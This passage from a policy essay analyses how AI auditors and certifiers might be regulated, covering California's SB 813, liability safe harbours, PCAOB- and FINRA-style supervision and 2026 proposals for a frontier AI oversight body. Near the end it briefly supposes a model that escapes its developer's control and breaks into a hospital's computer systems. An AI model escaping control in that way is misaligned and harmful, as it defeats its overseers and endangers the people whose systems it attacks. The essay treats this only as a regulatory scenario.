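A single clause deals with lawsuits over harm caused by AI. If someone has audited the system under a standard identified through the new law, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer gets no safe harbour and no presumption in its favour, so a jury may give the audit weight and still find the developer negligent.

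The clause probably changes little, because courts already consider industry practice when they decide what care is reasonable. It does make it harder for a victim to keep an audit out of evidence, or for a developer to argue that an audit settles the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says an audit can help reduce a company's liability. But the clause applies whatever the audit's result, so a victim could also use a critical report against the developer.

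The clause will matter even less until the agency identifies some standards. Mondaq reports that an executive order of 18 September moved up some of the deadlines under the two laws by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier companies.

SB 813 creates no special liability or immunity for certifiers. Breaking a standard identified under the law does not by itself make anyone liable. The agency must create a procedure for suspending or removing organizations, and must consider failings such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity. A person injured after a careless audit would have to sue the certifier under ordinary tort law, with the same difficulties that the heart patient's family would face. When an organization is removed, its clients lose no legal protection, since they never had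 any. California therefore lacks Ball's main safeguard against lenient certifiers, although developers also have less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

### One accident under four rules

Suppose a criminal who is never caught uses a certified model to break into the control systems of several factories and destroys $1 billion of equipment. The developer had skipped a routine test, which was careless but not grossly negligent, and the certifier carelessly failed to notice. A proper review would have revealed the weakness and prevented the attack.

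The developer can pay $1 billion, and the certifier has $50 million in assets and insurance. The factory owners have enough evidence to win an ordinary negligence case against the developer. For simplicity, assume they can recover from the certifier only if a statute makes it liable.

| Rule | Developer pays | Certifier pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
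| Full safe harbour | Nothing | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Rebuttable presumption, if the victims overcome it | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rebuttable presumption, if they do not | Nothing | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Safe harbour with certifier liability | Nothing | $50 million | $950 million |

Whether a presumption can be overcome depends on how much evidence the statute requires. Proof of the skipped test would probably have overcome the presumption in SB 813. The same proof might fail if a legislature wrote a stronger presumption, such as one that could be overcome only by clear and convincing evidence.

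Making the certifier liable instead of the developer helps these victims little because, unlike the developer, the certifier cannot cover their losses. If the statute required the certifier to carry $300 million of insurance, the most that OpenAI reportedly obtained for emerging AI risks, the victims would still bear $700 million.

Under Ball's $500 million threshold, the accident in the second row would be too large for the full safe harbour, and the developer would instead face either ordinary negligence or a presumption.

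The rules also affect whether the developer runs the test in the first place. Suppose the test costs $2 million, and without it there is a 2 percent chance of the attack. Under ordinary negligence, a developer that skips the test faces an expected cost of

0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million,

so running it is clearly worthwhile. If a presumption defeated half of all valid claims, the expected cost would fall to $10 million, which is still five times the price of the test. Under a full safe harbour it would be zero, apart from the risk of losing the certificate. A moderate presumption can therefore leave the developer with a strong reason to be careful, although half the victims with good claims would go unpaid.

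### The case for protection

Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to accept outside review where the law does not require it. Ball would offer it to developers that meet a higher standard of care than most companies must meet. The judiciary committee's staff suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. OpenAI's support for the California laws shows that a developer may favour voluntary auditing even without protection from liability, but it does not show that the developer will hire an auditor.

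A legislature that is willing to compel developers, as Illinois has done, does not need to offer them a reward. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would do this at the federal level. Like Ball's framework, it uses licensed private bodies, but it would require large developers to hire one of these verification organizations twice a year. The summary of the draft in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) mentions no protection from lawsuits.

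The need for a clear standard of care is a better argument for protection. Ball fears that without one, judges and juries with no expertise in AI will write the first rules, based on whichever accidents reach court. If a certifier published its standards, a developer would know before release which tests it had to run. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, replied that courts can already take good standards into account, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standards are bad. They are right about bad standards, but a developer that had followed a good one for years could still lose before a sceptical jury. A presumption would reduce that risk while leaving the standard open to challenge.

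Ball also compares AI with telephones and electricity. Someone defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would hold a power company responsible for every crime committed with a computer. He imagines a world of apes where one ape finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. He argues that she would soon stop selling the water if she were liable for everything her customers did with it.

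The analogy is weaker than it looks because frontier developers can monitor requests and train their models to refuse some of them, while a power company cannot tell whether a customer is running a hospital or a fraud. Ball himself includes monitoring and resistance to manipulation among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Liability for failing at those tasks is much narrower than liability for everything people do with the developer's models.

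Ball's criticism of the cost of lawsuits is stronger. By the estimates he cites, victims receive only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. The factory owners who won $1 billion in the table might keep about $500 million. The federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers about 85 percent, but it pays from a fund, which Ball's framework lacks. The comparison supports replacing lawsuits with another source of compensation, whereas a safe harbour alone would leave the factory owners with nothing.

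### Lenient certifiers and unpaid victims

The judiciary committee's staff feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Gujarat's environmental auditors, whom the plants chose and paid, show that this fear is realistic. A safe harbour increases the risk because the developer is buying legal protection as well as a good report, and a lenient certifier sells the same protection as a strict one.

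Ball's answer is the threat that every client will lose its protection if the commission revokes the certifier's licence. Suppose a lenient certifier would save a developer $30 million a year in compliance costs, and losing protection would cost the developer $500 million in expected claims. The developer would prefer a strict certifier only if the lenient one's yearly chance of losing its licence was higher by more than

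$30 million / $500 million = 6 percent.

That condition is hard to meet if disasters are rare and officials notice leniency only after one. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once. A commission that could fine a body, or suspend it for particular clients, would be more likely to carry out its threats.

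Protection can also weaken a developer's safety efforts. The committee's staff warned that a certified developer would do the minimum needed to keep its certificate and would have little reason to look for new dangers. Companies using its models might avoid investigating them, so that nobody could later show they had caused harm intentionally. Ball's framework is less open to this criticism than the March 2025 bill was, because it includes yearly audits and withholds protection from reckless developers. But a developer may release several models between audits, and it would still be protected from lawsuits over ordinary carelessness.

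Supporters have no equally good answer to the objection about victims. The academics and other experts who backed the early bill argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. Even if they are right and accidents become rarer, people hurt in the remaining accidents would lose their claims, while the benefit would go to everyone else.

A legislature that wanted a full safe harbour could pay those victims from a fund, as Congress did for vaccines. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 billion accident, the expected cost would be $10 million a year, or $1 million for each of ten certified developers. The developers could afford that, but after one year the fund would hold only 1 percent of the cost of such an accident. Either the government or the developers would have to commit in advance to covering the rest.

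## Supervising the gatekeepers

People injured by an AI model will rarely win a lawsuit against the evaluator that approved it, so lawsuits alone will not keep evaluators careful. A supervisor can inspect evaluators' work and punish carelessness before anyone gets hurt. Congress relied mainly on supervision when it reformed auditing after Enron and WorldCom.

### What Congress changed after Enron

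American accounting firms used to review one another. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a favourable report, which Andersen announced about a month after Enron went bankrupt. For auditors of listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation whose members the SEC appoints. Listed companies and brokers must fund it. Firms must register with the board before auditing a listed company. The board writes auditing standards, inspects firms, and can fine them or bar them from these audits. The SEC approves the standards and hears appeals.

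The board inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. Their public report describes audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Criticism of the firm's general quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

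The Act also changed the auditor's relationship with its client. An auditor may no longer keep an audit client's books, design its financial software, value its assets or run its internal audit. An audit committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets its fee. The lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief financial officer worked for the firm on that company's audit within the past year. California, by contrast, lets an AI auditor's staff join the developer as soon as they finish the audit.

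Congress did much less about auditors' liability. It gave investors longer to sue for fraud and made it a crime to destroy audit papers, but it left Section 11's due diligence defence unchanged and did not let investors sue those who merely aid a fraud. It was harsher on chief executives, who can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify a false financial report.

### Whether inspections improved audits

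So much changed in 2002 that comparing audits before and after that year cannot isolate the effect of inspections. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) instead compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom could not be inspected because their governments, including China's, refused to let American inspectors in. Auditors in countries that admitted inspectors more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups of auditors had not differed in these ways before inspections became possible.

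Inspections also affected how much investors and clients trusted auditors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) compared auditors and companies for which oversight began at different times, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after it began. This suggests that investors found the accounts more credible. Aobdia and Shroff (2017) found that inspected foreign auditors gained 4 to 6 percent in market share from uninspected competitors after the board published its reports. An AI evaluator might therefore welcome inspection if it helped win clients.

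Part of the improvement came from bad auditors leaving. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies in the years after the Act. These firms had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor. There are so few AI evaluators that losing even five could leave developers with hardly anyone to hire.

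The board still finds serious deficiencies in many of the audits it inspects, with rates of 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent. These figures probably overstate the problem, because inspectors tend to choose risky audits, and an audit that lacks evidence counts as deficient even if the accounts are correct.

A supervisor's inspection plans can leak to the firms it inspects. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that its staff had obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and reworked the papers for some of those audits. Former board employees who had joined KPMG helped get the lists. An AI supervisor's staff will get similar job offers from the firms they inspect, and better-paid ones from developers.

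Inspections would matter more in AI than in accounting because a careless evaluation may otherwise go unnoticed for years. Suppose evaluators sign 60 opinions on frontier models in a year, three of them carelessly, and inspectors choose 15 at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the careless three is

1 − (45 × 44 × 43) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.59.

A 59 percent chance of discovery within a year is a far stronger deterrent than the small chance that a disaster will expose the evaluator. However, inspectors must also be able to recognize carelessness, which is harder because AI evaluators have no settled standards. At first, inspectors could check simpler things, such as whether the evaluator tested the version named in its opinion, ran the tests it reported and followed up on warning signs.

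### How FINRA works

Most proposals for AI copy a different body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, meaning the industry funds it and helps write its rules while a government agency supervises it. Unlike the PCAOB, which inspects gatekeepers, an AI body modelled on FINRA would mainly supervise the developers.

*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes FINRA, which every brokerage firm must join before trading securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

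FINRA writes rules on matters such as honest dealing, record-keeping and the supervision of staff. Minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger ones need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA also examines its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them, or order them to repay customers. A broker it has barred for stealing from clients cannot move to another firm, because every firm is a member. Members can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

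FINRA and its predecessor have missed serious misconduct by their own members. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on Nasdaq avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC later required the predecessor to give the public more seats on its board. Bernard Madoff, who had sat on that board, ran his fraud from inside a member firm. FINRA responded by creating an office for whistleblowers.

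Some members of Congress want to transfer FINRA's powers to the SEC. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* quotes a technology executive who says that the brokers and advisers he talks to would prefer the transfer and that the SEC has fewer rules. If he is right, FINRA is stricter than many of its members would like, which is some evidence that they don't control it.

### The AI proposals of 2026

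Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Frontier developers would be its members, and a government agency could veto its decisions. Outside auditors would check every year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, it could require audits of the models too. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary.

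Google would give auditors a predefined set of documents, let the developer address their findings before the report is final, and send the report to the FARO in confidence. The predefined set is the most worrying of these limits. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack obtained most of their transcripts only because they noticed that OpenAI's first selection was incomplete. An auditor restricted to a standard set of documents could not have requested the rest.

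In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a standards body. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). If the tests found major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026). Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

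Days later, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Fortune (2026) states that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations. But Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has put such organizations under other agencies in futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. He also objects that the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological attack.

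Thomas would instead build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests models. CAISI could ask the self-regulatory organization for a rule by a fixed date and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. The organization's examiners would audit developers throughout a model's life, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests.

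| Plan | Status in early December 2026 | If a developer submits false information | If the reviewer is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Proposal | Developers attest to compliance; no penalty specified | No liability specified |
| Hassabis | Proposal; no sign that the body is operating | No penalty in published accounts | No liability in published accounts |
| Treasury-backed plan | Last reported under review in July | No penalty reported | No liability reported |
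| Thomas | Proposal | Sanctions for breaking rules; a specific penalty for false attestations about openly downloadable models | The supervisor can punish the organization for neglecting its duty |

Congress does not appear to be considering a bill for any of these bodies, but it has other options. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill on independent audits, which would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, and that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, a Republican.

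House Republicans still hope to pass a separate measure before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes a bill that would establish CAISI by statute and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so CAISI's whole annual budget would pay for about 100 of them.

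### Penalties for lying and for careless review

The plans don't address false submissions, which is a serious gap because the developer supplies most of the evidence. Under existing law, a company commits a crime if it knowingly lies to a federal agency about something important, but whether that law covers lies to a private body is less certain. A statute should settle this. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants executives to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her framework is not yet a bill. Perjury penalties suit statements of fact, such as which tests the company ran, better than predictions that a model is safe.

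Careless review is harder to deal with, because copying FINRA could leave victims with fewer people to sue. American courts have held that self-regulatory organizations are immune from private claims for damages over their regulatory work. Suing the government agency that oversees them is little more likely to succeed. Madoff's victims sued the SEC over its failed investigations and lost. If a body like FINRA tested a model itself and carelessly approved it, the heart patient's family would probably have no claim against the body. A legislature could preserve the family's weak claim by leaving the testing to separate evaluators and having the new body inspect those evaluators.

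### Constitutional limits on private regulators

Congress may not give government power to a private group unless a public agency keeps control of it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argues that this rule creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to copy FINRA. A private body may exercise public power without accountability unless it is closely supervised, but close supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

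Securities regulation has moved steadily towards closer supervision. In the 1930s, SEC chair William O. Douglas compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun behind the door that he hoped it would never need. Congress expanded the SEC's authority over exchanges and brokers' organizations in 1975, after self-regulation had proved inadequate. When FINRA tried to expel the broker Alpine Securities through an expedited process, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024, at an early stage of the case, that FINRA probably could not do this before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

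The horse-racing cases show how much control an agency may need over a private rule-maker. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. In November 2022 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held this arrangement unconstitutional. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change the rules, and the appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the amended law in 2023.

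In 2024 the New Orleans court accepted the new rulemaking arrangement but struck down the Authority's enforcement power, because the Authority could investigate and punish people without the FTC's approval. An appeals court in St. Louis disagreed about enforcement the same year. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and told the courts to reconsider in light of another case. In that case it had allowed a private company to help calculate charges on telephone carriers, because a federal agency made the final decision.

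An AI statute can follow the same principle. The private body would design tests, run or supervise them and recommend what to do, but only the agency could block a release or expel a developer. Cato itself favours keeping such decisions with an agency, or at least delaying their effect until an agency has promptly reviewed them. It worries about delay, but the fixed deadlines it proposes would partly address that. For instance, a statute could give the agency ten days to confirm or reject a recommendation and require the model to stay in internal testing in the meantime.

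Giving a government agency the final decision addresses the constitutional objection better than the practical one. An agency with few experts would tend to approve whatever the private body recommended, so its decision would be a formality. Thomas's plan to turn CAISI into a full supervisor addresses that problem, but only if Congress gives CAISI enough money and staff.

The private body's board may also be hard to keep independent. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and he wants only the board to be able to remove its members. But in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that PCAOB members had too much protection from dismissal, and the SEC can now remove them at will. A government agency appoints the PCAOB's members, but not FINRA's. If the government chose an AI body's first board, as Thomas allows, a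 court might treat those members as government officials too.

Some lawmakers would leave the decision to halt a model to a court. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, citing Reuters and Politico, describes a bill under which independent evaluators who find an imminent danger must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their work. The department could then ask a judge to halt the model but could not halt it alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead wants an agency that can block a release immediately. A judge protects developers better against political pressure, but an agency would be faster when a model is already attacking other people's computers.

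Cato would also divide the work among several private bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biology to the health department, while CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. Smaller bodies would have less power to abuse. But frontier models are general-purpose, so each model would need approval from several bodies, which would compete for the same few experts. It is also unclear which body would take responsibility for a model that escapes its developer's control and then breaks into a hospital's computer systems.

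### Capture by a dozen companies

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they supervise, which economists call capture. An AI body would be especially vulnerable because it would have few members, perhaps a dozen by Thomas's estimate. If twelve members paid equal fees, each would provide more than 8 percent of the total, compared with about 0.03 percent for an average FINRA member. Developers could also influence the body without money, since its staff would depend on them for technical knowledge and perhaps for their next jobs.

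A majority of independent board members helps, but that majority can be small. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so if two public governors regularly voted with the industry, industry's side would win 12 to 10. The Council on Foreign Relations calls a related danger "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest that gradually change the board's priorities.

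Thomas would require a candidate for an independent seat to win majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. He argues that this would produce people the industry respects. It would also let developers reject anyone they expected to be strict, which seems to outweigh that benefit. A better rule would let developers comment on candidates but not veto them.

His reply to the worry about small numbers is stronger. Supervisors and journalists can watch a dozen companies far more closely than 3,000, and each developer wants someone to scrutinize its rivals. This rivalry should help when one company breaks a rule that the others follow, but not when all of them would benefit from a weak rule, such as one that limits what auditors can see. The main protection then is the supervisor's power to write the rule.

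Reformers also disagree about where the money should come from. Thomas suggests charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of that power and also develop models or own shares in developers. The Council on Foreign Relations would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but would not let industry money influence the definition of a safe model. Compulsory fees at a rate set by Congress would be a workable compromise if no developer could reduce its payment after an unfavourable decision.

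Capture can begin before a self-regulatory body exists. A critic in Tech Policy Press argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Capture is a more serious objection to an AI version of FINRA than the constitutional one. Congress can meet most of the constitutional objection by careful drafting, but the body will depend on developers' knowledge no matter how its board is chosen or how it is funded.

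### Langenbucher's alternative

Langenbucher would regulate gatekeepers directly, through accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the company whose product it assesses, that company's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the product. Its staff may not help design, market or use such products, and it may not sell consulting that could compromise its judgement.

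A strict version of the rule about competitors would bar PwC from auditing either OpenAI or Anthropic, because PwC resells OpenAI's ChatGPT and so has a reason to be lenient with OpenAI and perhaps harsh with Anthropic. The strict version might exclude several large accounting firms, so a legislature would have to help specialist evaluators grow before applying the rule fully.

Langenbucher wants a body inside the client to help lawyers and engineers understand each other. It could be a dedicated AI committee of the board, an internal team or a single director. In one survey she cites, 40 percent of companies gave a board committee responsibility for AI in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2024. But few people are both independent of the company and expert in AI, so many of these committees may add little. A developer could reduce the problem by letting its committee hire a technical adviser whom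 managers could not dismiss.

Langenbucher would combine these arrangements with her public testing methods and short certificates. In the ransomware case, the public method might include how many testers tried to defeat the safeguards, how experienced they were and how long they had. The certificate would give the model version, the date and the result. A customer could then have noticed that the evaluator had tested an outdated version, without learning how to defeat the current version's safeguards.

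If evaluators published their methods, they would lose some competitive advantage, and an early method might become customary before anyone found its flaws. Langenbucher accepts these drawbacks because the market would otherwise be full of certificates that nobody can compare. Developers might also train their models to pass a published test. Evaluators can make this harder by publishing the kinds of questions they ask but keeping the exact questions secret.

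These proposals need an inspector to enforce them. TÜV was an officially designated body when it certified PIP's breast implants, but it still did not check what was inside them. An inspector with the PCAOB's powers could have chosen the PIP file, asked why nobody had compared the silicone purchases with the declared recipe, and required TÜV to change its methods.
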